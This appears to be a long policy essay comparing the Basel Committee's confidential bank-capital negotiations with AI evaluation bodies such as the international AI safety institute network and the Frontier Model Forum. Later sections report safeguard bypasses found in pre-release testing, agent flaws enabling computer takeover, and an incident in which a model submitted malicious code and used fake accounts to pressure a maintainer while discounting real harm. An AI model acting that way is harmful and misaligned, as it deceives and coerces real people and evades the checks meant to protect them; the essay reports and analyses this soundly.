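To get the bottom figure, a bank multiplies each asset by a weight that reflects its risk. If the minimum ratio is 8%, a $100 loan with a weight of 100% requires $8 of capital, and one with a weight of 50% requires $4. Most of the Committee's long arguments have been about who chooses the weights. Supervisors can fix them in a table (the standardised approach) or let banks work them out with their own statistical models.

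The Committee has agreed on three sets of standards: Basel I in 1988, Basel II in 2004 and Basel III in 2010. It finished Basel III with further reforms in 2017 and 2019.

### From working group to national law

The best public account of how the Committee negotiates is *Bank Capital Reforms* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. GAO auditors read nearly 600 internal documents that American officials wrote during the final Basel III talks, and interviewed participants. The United States has four members on the Committee: the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

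Technical experts in working groups wrote the proposals, and a policy group managed their work. The main Committee of senior officials set priorities and settled the text, which the governors and heads of supervision of all 28 jurisdictions then endorsed. When a working group could not agree, it sent the options upwards, and any higher group could send a proposal back. The Committee's charter asks members to send people senior enough to commit their institutions.

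The Committee decides by consensus at every level, without a vote, which gives each member something close to a veto. When members cannot agree, the Committee either allows "national discretion", a choice between approved alternatives, or keeps the old rule. For example, American law forbids regulators to rely on credit-rating agencies' grades of borrowers, so the final standard has one method that uses those grades and another that does not. The Committee kept the old rule for banks' holdings of government debt.

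The hardest bargaining concerned the "output floor", which limits how much capital a bank can save by using its own models. Under the floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. If a bank's models give $50 billion and the standardised approach gives $100 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. At a minimum capital ratio of 8%, this raises its required capital from $4 billion to $5.8 billion. Officials of the Committee's secretariat told GAO that this dispute delayed the 2017 reforms by a year, so meeting in private evidently did not make the members compromise quickly.

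The resulting standards are soft law. They have no legal force of their own, but members may put them into national law. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* explains that the Committee's charter is not a treaty and that the Committee has no legal personality. In the United States, the banking agencies propose a regulation, take public comments and issue a final version. In the European Union, the Parliament and the member governments pass legislation. Many countries with no seat on the Committee adopt its standards too.

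### What outsiders can see

The Committee publishes a good deal. The table sorts its practice by the five kinds of information that a body can hide or reveal.

| | Public | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Overall results of studies of a draft's effects | Figures for individual banks |
| Discussion | Topics and a summary of conclusions | Meetings and internal papers |
| Who said what | Comment letters from outsiders | Members' positions |
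| Decision | Consultation drafts and final standards | Options that members considered and dropped |
| Compliance | Progress reports and graded reviews | Bank data that reviewers used |

The third row matters most for detecting capture. The Basel Committee posts public comments on its website, so anyone can read what a bank's trade association asked for, but outsiders can't see which government took up the request or what it gave in return.

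After its May 2026 meeting, the Basel Committee (2026) reported that members had discussed private credit, cryptoassets and the danger that frontier AI models might speed up cyberattacks on banks, but it did not attribute views to particular members. This level of detail is usual for its press releases. In October the Basel Committee (2026) published final measures against "window dressing", in which a large bank temporarily shrinks around reporting dates to look less important to the financial system. On the same day it opened a public consultation on how it identifies such banks.

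GAO's *Bank Capital Reforms* (2026), a second report, examines the confidentiality rules. Since 2013 the Committee's internal regulations have required members to keep discussions and the underlying papers confidential. Members' staff do not sign confidentiality agreements, and the regulations set no penalties for breaches. American officials thought the Committee could cut off a member's access to its documents or expel the member by consensus, but they knew of no breach by American staff.

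These officials said confidentiality promotes "open and honest dialogue". They added that the Committee does not want outsiders to see positions it may never adopt. FDIC officials said their staff attend on instructions from the agency's leaders and need to be able to share those leaders' positions.

This differs from Alan Greenspan's defence of secrecy at the Federal Reserve, which was that members should be free to think aloud. A Basel representative has less freedom to change her mind because she speaks for an agency. Candour for her mostly means revealing what her agency really needs and where it could compromise. Stasavage's theory of posturing in front of an audience applies well here, but nobody has been able to test it on the Committee. The Committee publishes no transcripts, even after a delay, and it has had no sudden change in disclosure, like the Fed's in 1993, that would allow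 a before-and-after comparison. The main evidence that secrecy makes members more candid is testimony from officials who work under it.

### Notes, archives and requests for information

American agencies have kept their negotiating positions from the public for years after the talks ended. GAO finished a full version of its first report in December 2024, seven years after the 2017 agreement. The public version omits statements about the agencies' positions because the agencies deemed them "controlled unclassified information", a label for material that the government restricts even though it is not a state secret. The public version shows that American officials wanted to curb banks' internal models and bring foreign banks' requirements closer to American ones, but not what they demanded or conceded on any particular reform. GAO itself could not obtain the Committee's unpublished papers.

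One argument for keeping even old positions secret is that the same agencies will negotiate again, and their counterparts would like to know how far they gave way last time. That would justify a long delay in publication more easily than permanent secrecy, especially for positions on provisions that have since been settled.

Later disclosure also depends on someone having kept the papers. GAO found that the agencies differ on this:

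- The Federal Reserve's policy expressly covers work in international organisations, and guidance from January 2024 requires staff to document their decisions, actions and deliberations.
- The FDIC's policy does not mention the Committee, but a separate procedure tells staff to write meeting notes and archive the papers.
- The OCC treated papers from the Committee as official records only once staff used them to write an American regulation.

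OCC staff wrote documents on the final Basel III standards in 2017 and 2019, but the agencies did not propose a regulation until 2023. In the meantime, staff had no clear instruction to keep their notes, which was a weakness in the OCC's approach. The OCC accepted the auditors' recommendation and promised new guidance by April 2026.

Hardly anyone asks to see these records. From 2019 to 2024, the three agencies received more than 16,800 requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, but only three requests concerned the Basel Committee. The Federal Reserve received two of these and withheld the records it found on the grounds that they were confidential financial information and internal deliberation. The FDIC received the third and released the data, which concerned the effects of Basel I.

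OCC officials suggested that consultation with industry may explain the low number of requests. If so, the people who most want the information work for banks and have easier ways of getting it. Others may not know what to ask for or may expect a refusal. Either way, the legal right to request documents has done little to make the Committee more open.

All three agencies told GAO that they would respond to formal requests from the congressional committees that oversee them, and the FDIC said it would not claim confidentiality in response to one. If the notes still exist, legislators could therefore act as the intermediate audience that sees what the public cannot.

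### Data that banks give voluntarily

Officials offer a separate argument for protecting banks' figures. Before the Committee settles a standard, it estimates the draft's effects. Members send banks a common template for reporting their capital, loans and trading positions, which the banks fill in voluntarily. In the United States, the Federal Reserve collects the answers and passes them on without the banks' names. Analysts then apply the proposed weights and compare each bank's new capital requirement with its current one.

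Everyone who works on such a study must sign an agreement to keep the data confidential, even after the study ends. They may not transfer data off the premises of the Bank for International Settlements or use it for their own agency's purposes. The ban on agency use may matter as much to a bank as protection from competitors, because a supervisor could otherwise use the bank's honest answers about its weaknesses to take action against it. American officials told GAO that without confidentiality, banks might stop volunteering data, which would leave the Committee unable to assess the impact of its standards.

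The argument is plausible, and it has a parallel in AI testing, where public institutes depend on developers for much of what they know. But it is untested, since the Committee has never tried publishing the figures. Banks have a reason to take part whatever the privacy rules, because their figures influence how strict the standard will be, and a bank that refused would leave that influence to its competitors. Regulators could also make the reporting compulsory. And the argument covers only data about particular banks, so it doesn't justify hiding what the German or American representative said about a draft.

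Relying on confidential data from the regulated companies also makes it harder for outsiders to check the rules. In 2015 the Committee tested a draft standard for market risk, the risk of losses when the prices of a bank's investments move. The standardised approach required close to nine times as much capital as the banks' own models did, and the Committee readjusted its proposal. The draft formula may have been far too harsh, or the models may have been too lenient, which was one of the worries behind the reforms. Outsiders could see the average gap but not the figures needed to judge between these explanations.

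### Did large banks capture Basel II?

Basel II is the best-known case in which critics accuse the Committee of serving the banks. Under Basel I, nearly all loans to companies had the same risk weight, whether the borrower was sound or close to bankruptcy. Basel II let banks set the weights from their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default, provided supervisors had approved their systems. Under its formula, if a bank put the yearly chance of default on a standard corporate loan at 1%, the weight was about 92% and the required capital was about $7.40 per $100 lent. If the bank put the chance at 0.1%, the weight was about 30% and the required capital about $2.40.

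Lall (2012) argues in *From failure to failure* that large international banks captured the process by reaching the drafters early. Few people know when a technical committee is about to rewrite a rule. Those who do can talk to the drafters before a draft is published for comment, after which its basic design is hard to change. Large banks had this early access, partly through their trade association, the Institute of International Finance, while smaller banks and developing countries did not. Lall thinks this is why Basel II allowed internal models and favoured the banks able to use them, and he expected Basel III to fail for similar reasons.

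A trial calculation that US agencies published in 2005 gives this account some support. The Committee said it wanted to keep the overall level of capital about the same, but in the trial the new method cut minimum required capital by 15.5% in total and by 26% for the median bank. The 2008 financial crisis is weaker evidence than people often assume, because American banks were not yet using Basel II when it began.

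Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, used archives and interviews to compare what lobbyists wanted from the Committee with what they got. He agrees that the banks had extraordinary access, but finds that it often failed to bring them influence. The Committee's published drafts contain evidence for each author's view. The Committee refused to let banks use full models of the risk in their whole loan portfolio, which many large banks had wanted. It also insisted on a new capital charge for operational risk (losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems), although the industry objected. But it cut the planned charge from about 20% of minimum capital to 12%, and in 2003 it agreed to the banks' request to stop requiring capital against expected losses. Some concessions had little to do with global banks. The German government, for example, fought for lower risk weights on loans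 to small and medium-sized companies.

Lall and Young could agree on what the final text says and still disagree about why each provision is there. Supervisors had their own reasons to want better risk measurement, since Basel I's crude risk weights had encouraged banks to sell safe loans and keep risky ones that needed the same capital. To settle this, a researcher would need to know what the members thought before the banks approached them. Suppose a working group's March draft gives an asset a weight of 100%, the drafters meet with banks in April, and the June draft gives it 50%. The change would suggest that the banks influenced the draft. If the working group had already settled on 50% in February, the meeting probably made no difference.

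The researcher would also need a full list of requests, including failed ones and those from small banks and consumer groups. If Lall is right, requests made early and in private should have succeeded more often than similar requests in public letters. If Young is right, the difference should be small once we account for what supervisors already wanted. Even clear influence would not prove capture, since the banks' arguments may have been good.

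Such evidence probably exists for the final Basel III talks in the documents GAO read. But the auditors were not asked to look for capture, and the agencies had them remove statements about how American members responded to outside comments. According to the public version, Federal Reserve officials initiated five meetings with the largest US banks between February 2015 and June 2016, where they discussed the proposed reforms, encouraged the banks to send comment letters and asked for data. The FDIC and the OCC did not seek out the industry in this way, although the OCC met banks that contacted it. The Committee held at least five meetings with industry between 2014 and 2016.

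On market risk, the Committee replaced a 2013 proposal with a method that American firms had called less burdensome because they already used something similar. A less burdensome method is a better rule if it measures the risk equally well. The same private process also removed some of what large banks had gained from Basel II. The 2017 reforms abolished internal models for operational risk, restricted them for credit risk and added the stricter output floor. These losses are hard to explain if early access reliably gets banks what they want, though supervisors had much stronger political support after the crisis than before it.

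### Consultation and national law as safeguards

Barr and Miller (2006), in *Global Administrative Law*, defend the Committee against the charge that it is an unaccountable club, arguing that outsiders get two chances to be heard. First, the Committee publishes its drafts and revises them after receiving comments, much as a national regulator does. Each country then has to turn the standard into law through its own procedures, with further consultation and often questions from legislators, so public institutions can still reject what the Committee negotiated in private.

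Public consultation, the first of these safeguards, has some effect. GAO counted 13 consultation papers on the final Basel III standards and about 750 comment letters. In 2014 the Committee proposed to stop using credit ratings altogether, but it later restored them, largely because of the comments.

It is less clear whom this safeguard serves. The auditors sorted the letters by country and did not report how many came from banks. American organisations sent 47 letters on the standardised approach to credit risk but only eight on the output floor, perhaps because American law already imposed a floor on American banks. People write when a rule will burden them and they understand it. The depositors and taxpayers who would suffer from a bank's failure rarely meet either condition. Anyone drafting AI rules should expect the same imbalance, since the public has little time to study either risk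 weights or model evaluations.

National law-making is the stronger safeguard. Barr saw this after he became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in 2022 and led its first attempt to put the final Basel III standards into American law. In July 2023 the agencies issued a proposal, which they estimated would raise capital requirements for most American banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets. Banks fought it publicly, with television advertisements as well as comment letters, and the agencies never finalised it.

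The national stage gave outsiders a real chance to stop a privately negotiated standard, and large banks used it most effectively. They had failed to defeat the rule's main terms in Basel, but publicity and open procedures gave them another opportunity to weaken it. Industry can therefore do damage through public proceedings as well as private ones.

### Reviewing and grading each other's laws

The Committee cannot fine anyone or overrule a national law. Since 2012 it has relied on a peer review programme. The programme publishes a dashboard of each jurisdiction's self-reported progress in adopting the agreed standard, and separately assesses how the jurisdiction's regulations compare with that standard.

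For each assessment, the Committee's secretary general chooses a team leader, usually a senior official from another member, and the secretariat picks experts from other institutions. The team reads the country's laws and regulations and, where these depart from the standard, uses confidential bank data to estimate how much the difference matters. The team proposes a grade, a second group reviews the draft report, and the full Committee approves it for publication. The four grades were "compliant", "largely compliant", "materially non-compliant" and "non-compliant". In October 2025 the Basel Committee (2025) renamed the third grade "partially non-compliant", a milder term, to make the order of the grades clearer.

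Some members thought the programme's assessments were too mechanical, according to ORF America's *Basel Committee at 50*, and assessors kept finding that the standards were ambiguous. The programme went ahead anyway, and GAO lists five assessments of the United States between 2014 and 2023.

In December 2014 the Committee publicly graded American capital rules "largely compliant" and those of the European Union "materially non-compliant". It gave its lowest grade to the part of the European rules that exempted certain derivatives trades from a capital charge, and the EU has kept that exemption. Other jurisdictions amended their rules during their assessments and received better grades as a result, so counting bad grades understates the programme's influence. Peer review seems able to get members to correct deviations they are willing to give up, but it has a weaker record when a deviation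 has strong domestic support.

The assessments compare laws with standards. They do not show whether banks obey those laws, and there is little to assess when a country has not written the law. If an AI agreement copied the programme, its members could learn which governments had passed the promised rules, but they would need another way to find out what developers were doing.

### Why some members complied and the United States did not

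After a one-year postponement during the pandemic, the Committee expected members to apply the 2017 reforms from January 2023. The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) reported that, in March 2026, about 75% of member jurisdictions had implemented the outstanding standards or were about to. The rest had only told the Committee of their plans.

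The United States was among the countries late to implement the 2017 framework. On 19 March 2026 its banking agencies issued new proposals, which Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes as a second full attempt to do so. The proposals formally withdraw the 2023 version (Holland & Knight, 2026). They may modestly lower overall capital levels, according to RegAlert's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), whereas the 2023 version would have raised them. The agencies set no deadline for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026).

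On 1 December Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's former post, told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on the final rules by the end of the month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). If the vote passes, the United States will adopt the rules nine years after its officials joined the consensus in Basel.

All the members negotiated in the same closed meetings, so secrecy cannot explain why some complied and others did not. Secrecy may have helped them reach an agreement, but it may also have made the agreement easier to attack later, since American opponents could say that officials had settled the terms abroad and in private. The delay has no single cause, though, and banks facing higher capital requirements would also have objected to a text negotiated in public.

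Peer review does not explain the difference either, because the dashboard exposed every late member to the same embarrassment and the United States tolerated it for years.

Market pressure explains more. Many countries without a seat adopt the standards, even though they took no part in the talks and are not subject to the Committee's reviews. A likely reason is that investors and foreign supervisors have more trust in banks that meet a familiar standard, and a bank from a small country needs that trust to borrow and operate abroad. The United States needs it much less, because foreign banks depend on access to the American market.

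Pressure from competitors can also work against compliance. In January 2025 Britain's bank regulator postponed its version of the final rules to January 2027, saying it wanted more clarity about American plans. The EU delayed its new rules on banks' trading for similar reasons. Each government was willing to impose costs on its own banks if others did the same, but hesitation by the United States, the largest financial power, gave the rest a reason to wait. An international agreement on AI safety would face the same problem, and the most reluctant party may well be the country where most of the leading developers are based.

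### Who objects to the secrecy, and why

Complaints about the Committee used to come mainly from people who thought it too close to the banks or too remote from everyone else. One example is *The Basel Committee and Global Governance*, a paper on the website of the Group of Twenty-Four, which represents developing countries in monetary affairs. It argues that the Committee lacks accountability and political legitimacy, and that a structure which may have suited the Group of Ten became inadequate once the Committee's standards spread worldwide. Developing countries come under pressure to adopt rules they had little or no part in writing. They mainly want a share in the decisions, which publishing transcripts would not give them.

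Large banks now object to secrecy as well. In September 2023 their American trade associations told the agencies that the Basel III proposal relied on data and analysis the public could not see, and asked them to publish the material and start again. Their procedural objection was fair, because people cannot comment properly on calculations they cannot check. It was also a way to delay a rule that would have cost the banks money. Banks had supplied some of the underlying figures on condition that they stayed confidential. Regulators could respect that condition and still answer the objection by publishing totals and methods. Banks have shown less interest in publishing records of their own meetings with supervisors.

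Republican leaders of the House Financial Services Committee, who had criticised the 2023 proposal, requested the two GAO reports. The findings are useful whatever the leaders' motive. The auditors found that an agency had no clear rule for keeping its negotiating papers, which matters as much to reformers worried about capture as to opponents of higher capital requirements.

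## The network of government AI safety institutes

The nearest AI equivalent to the Basel Committee is a network of public bodies that compare how they test AI models. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It does not write standards for its members to put into law, and it cannot give orders to developers.

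The American and British institutes, which have tested some of the most capable models before release, have no such power either. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, is a research directorate inside a government department. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), the British government attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

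### Joint tests

The members' most concrete shared work has been a series of joint testing exercises. In the first, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, skill in several languages and a tendency to make things up. In the second, members ran safety tests on two models in ten languages. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language, and automated graders sometimes disagreed with human ones. The third, in mid-2025, tested whether AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, would leak private data, assist fraud or mount cyberattacks. The testers focused more on how to run such tests than on the scores.

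Small differences in testing method can produce very different results. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task on each try. An institute that allows one try would report a 20% success rate, while an institute that allows ten independent tries and counts any success would report about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both figures are correct, but a minister who saw them side by side might think they described different models.

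The first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so the testers needed no company's permission and had little to keep secret. Tests of unreleased models need the developer's cooperation, and governments have mostly arranged such tests separately with each company.

### What outsiders can see

The network's meetings are closed, but its members publish summaries and guidance. The table gives the same five kinds of information as the Basel Committee table.

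| | Public | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Reports on joint exercises and on some institutes' own tests | Dangerous test questions, unrepaired flaws and unpublished results |
| Discussion | Lists of agreed points and open questions | The meetings themselves |
| Who said what | Articles that institutes publish under their own names | Positions that members take in meetings |
| Decision | Press releases and a best-practice document | Options that members considered and dropped |
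| Compliance | No reviews of members, unlike Basel's | Nothing for members to report |

Nobody outside the meetings can tell whether closing them makes members more candid. Researchers had transcripts of Federal Reserve meetings to study, but there are no public transcripts of these meetings, and participants have said little publicly about how frankly they speak.

The usual argument for secrecy also seems weaker for some of the network's work. An official loses little by admitting in public that she is unsure how many times to run a test. She might be much more reluctant to admit that her institute had failed to contain a model, or that a developer had given it too little time. But developers' representatives took part in the San Diego discussions, and companies joined the members again in Seoul in July 2026, so even a closed meeting may include the people whose cooperation her institute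 needs.

### The best-practice document

The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the eight points of agreement and five open questions that the members published after San Diego. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat a test. They did not agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be, and they left open how much evaluators should disclose when their methods could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

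In July 2026, the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed more detailed guidance, a 20-page manual called *Best Practice*. It is for third-party evaluators, the organisations that test models they did not build, and covers automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators first decide what they want to measure and why, then choose suitable tests, try them on a small scale, run them in full and look for errors.

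Evaluators can often raise a model's score by rewording the instructions, and they should do so to find out the most the model can do. But if they adjust the wording on the same questions that produce the final score, that score will be misleadingly high. The network therefore suggests using a handful of questions for exploration, 70% to 80% for adjustment and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. It also advises evaluators to keep complete logs and record every setting they tried, so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

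The document does not commit member governments to anything. It is addressed to evaluators and uses "should" throughout. A government could endorse all of it without testing any models, sharing its results with another member or acting on what it found. The institutes have not promised to meet the document's standard of openness in their own confidential tests. The document may still improve testing if evaluators find it useful.

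The network's manual also leaves out much of what matters most for frontier safety. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents or of how a model tends to behave, studies of whether a model makes people better at dangerous tasks, or how to interpret results.

### Looking for disagreement between governments

The manual contains a few open questions, such as which checks an evaluator with little money should do first, but it does not attribute views to any member. Outsiders can learn a little more by comparing the manual with the eight points from San Diego. Two of those points have no counterpart in the manual's instructions: that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, and that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.

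One harmless explanation is that the manual covers running tests and leaves most questions of reporting for later. That fits the point about non-specialists better than the one about languages, because language affects the choice of tests and had been the subject of a joint exercise. A member may have objected, or the drafters may have run out of space. The public texts show what changed between February and July but not who wanted the change.

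American influence is easier to trace because the manual builds openly on a draft that NIST had already released for public comment. NIST noted in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the consensus reflected many of its own institute's efforts, and said that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. British statements about the same work focus on trust and the adoption of AI. The two governments evidently want different things from the network, but we can't tell from their statements whether they argued over any particular test.

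Developers' influence is harder to detect. Their representatives helped to raise the open questions in San Diego, and no public record separates their suggestions from the officials'. The text shows little sign of capture, since it calls for more rigour and documentation from evaluators than a company seeking an easy test would want. The more worrying possibility is that industry influenced the choice of subjects, because no developer is likely to object to a manual on automated question-and-answer tests. To find out, outsiders would need the list of topics that members considered and rejected.

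The Canadian institute has publicly argued for "maximum transparency", in an article described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It would have evaluators publish the purpose and methods of a test, but withhold material such as questions about biological weapons or working methods for defeating safeguards. This exception is close to Prat's third-party rationale for secrecy. Singapore's institute wrote about how to test complete AI systems, and France's about what to prioritise when resources are short. Signed articles like these let readers see who holds which view while the meetings stay closed, although outsiders do not know whether the institutes defended the same views in private.

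### How institutes get access to unreleased models

At a summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It planned to work with the British institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Developers have sometimes also given testers models with the safeguards removed, so that the testers could measure what a criminal might do after getting past those safeguards.

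When the American government announced the 2024 agreements, it did not say who would decide whether to make a finding public, or what a company would have to do if a finding was serious.

In November 2024, the American and British institutes published a joint report on their pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model had by then been on the market for about four weeks. The institutes tested its abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development, as well as its safeguards, and found that publicly known methods could routinely bypass the safeguards in the version they tested. They warned that their tests were limited, and they did not say whether the model was safe enough to release.

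In 2025, American testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker control the computer and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day, and it disclosed the episode weeks later.

The second episode is a good argument for confidentiality, since publishing the flaws at once would have helped attackers. It is less clear why the public had to wait for the first report, because the tricks were already known. In both episodes the developer decided how to respond to the finding. Outsiders cannot tell how many other problems the institutes reported to developers, or how many of those the developers did not address.

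### A test that went wrong

Britain's AI Security Institute was unusually frank in a more recent publication. In July 2026, the same month that the network completed its manual, the institute discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people outside the tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted. It published a report on the incident and later tightened its security and monitoring.

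Its researchers then recreated the situation in simulations and questioned the model about what it was doing. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often decided that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but other companies' models behaved similarly.

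The institute disclosed its own failure as well as the model's, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a public body will always hide embarrassing evidence. But the investigation covered only one kind of behaviour after one incident, not the model's overall abilities or whether Anthropic should have released it. An incident involving members of the public is also harder to keep quiet than a poor test score, so the institute's openness here may be weak evidence of how open it is about its routine work.

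### September 2026

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that the company had never bypassed the institute before. OpenAI let the institute test its Astra model at about the same time.

The July incident made the timing look suspicious. *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave no reason for leaving the institute out and did not connect the decision with the July findings. Another explanation is better documented. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said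 this had been the policy for every new frontier model, and that the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to some American organisations and that the company was working with the government to widen access.

The request also affected models that the two companies released on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again give Britain early access if they wished.

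The network had no binding power to stop the United States, which helped to found it, from asking companies to keep their models from Britain, which coordinates it. The companies' access agreements with Britain were voluntary, so they could agree to the request without breaking any law. The White House made the request without announcing it and dropped it less than three weeks after the press revealed it. Publicity may have helped, but the two governments may equally have settled the matter in private.

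The episode also shows why voluntary access could distort what an institute publishes, even if no company ever threatens it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing an embarrassing finding is worth 5 units to the public but creates a 20% chance that the developer will withhold its next model. If losing access to that model would do 30 units of harm, the expected loss is 0.2 × 30 = 6 units, which exceeds the benefit, so a conscientious director would keep the finding private. Opening the network's meetings would not remove this pressure, but a legal right to test models would.

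For now, each institute is accountable to its own government. British ministers can demand answers from their institute, and members of Congress have asked why the American one stopped publishing reports on models. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that the American institute's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, though others expect the closer connection to bring the institute more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. No outside body can question the network as a whole, and people abroad who use a model have no way to question the institute that tested it.

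### Technical focus or retreat from safety?

MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* drew attention to the removal of "safety" from the network's name. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* presented the change as a longer-term effort to make evaluations rigorous and comparable.

One argument for the second interpretation is that governments with different politics can agree on measurement. The Trump administration had shown little enthusiasm for international safety rules, but it stayed in the network, hosted the San Diego meeting and accepted the same eight points as everyone else. Good measurements could also matter a great deal once someone has the power to use them. The European code of practice, for instance, already requires developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible, so the network's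 advice could gain some force through Europe's rules.

The argument that the network has retreated depends more on the questions it has left unsettled than on its name. When the network was founded, its members issued a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI. A year later, they listed as an open question whether evaluations should use risk models, which explain how a capability could lead to real harm. The question is open partly because some tests only measure performance on public benchmarks. However, a test score is of limited use to a government that has no explanation of how harm could occur.

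The change of name is weak evidence. The British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their own names earlier in 2025, and the British one kept investigating dangerous behaviour. The members may also have only postponed the subjects missing from the manual. They say they started with automated tests because new evaluators are likely to begin with them. After the Seoul meeting, apparently the network's latest, they promised to pay particular attention to agents next.

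Smaller groups are doing some of the missing work. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop in October, with 30 participants. The South Korean participants presented methods for attacking the safeguards of models that handle more than text, a subject the network's manual excludes.

The members seem to have narrowed what they discuss together, which has probably made agreement easier. But "retreat" suggests they gave up firm commitments, and they had made hardly any. Even a complete manual on testing agents would not settle what a government should do when a model fails the test and its developer wants to release it anyway.

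## The Frontier Model Forum: AI companies sharing safety information in confidence

Since 2025, the Frontier Model Forum has run a formal channel through which some AI developers can warn one another about dangerous flaws in their models. Outsiders see none of these reports. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum as a non-profit in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later.

### Members, money and the agreement

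According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, the companies fund the Forum through membership fees and oversee it through a board of their representatives. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one board member from each company, and at least four of the six work in policy, public affairs or global affairs. Operating revenue for the 2025 financial year was $3 million, less than a third of the American institute's budget. To join, a company must show that it can build or widely deploy frontier models, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute.

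In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out the three kinds of information it covers:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security. They include jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards.
- Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, and may include details of who is responsible.
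- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or mounting cyberattacks.

The Forum has not published the agreement, but it has disclosed that recipients may use a report for only nine purposes, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. The known terms do not oblige any company to send a report.

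While its members were still working out the terms, the Forum tried simpler briefings. It alerted researchers at other member companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic had written up and to OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models. The two companies had already published this material, so the briefings provide little evidence about whether members will share flaws they would rather keep quiet.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

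The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, terms people often use interchangeably, and treats incident response as a third activity.

The Frontier Model Forum deals with information sharing, which is distinct from incident reporting and incident response. Suppose a developer discovers that an odd phrasing gets its model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Telling other developers so that they can check their own models is information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions. If somebody uses the trick and causes serious harm, the developer may have to notify an authority, as European rules require in some cases. This is incident reporting, which follows a specific event and usually runs only from company to government.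 Blocking the trick and finding out who used it is incident response. In slides for a NIST workshop that month, the Forum stated that it was "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

The Forum wants to keep sharing and reporting separate mainly because it expects companies to hold back if joining a private exchange can trigger a duty to tell a regulator, which is plausible. The Forum also recommends using voluntary channels for near misses and early warning signs that fall short of a reportable incident, and wants the companies that must report to help define what counts as one. Much of the useful evidence from before anyone was hurt could then be in a channel regulators cannot read, and a narrower legal definition of an incident would make the public depend more on what companies volunteer.

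### One flaw, several models

Imagine that testers at a member company find a passage of text that, added to almost any request, makes their model help with a cyberattack. They try it on two rivals' models and it works there too. Most of what happens next is up to the companies:

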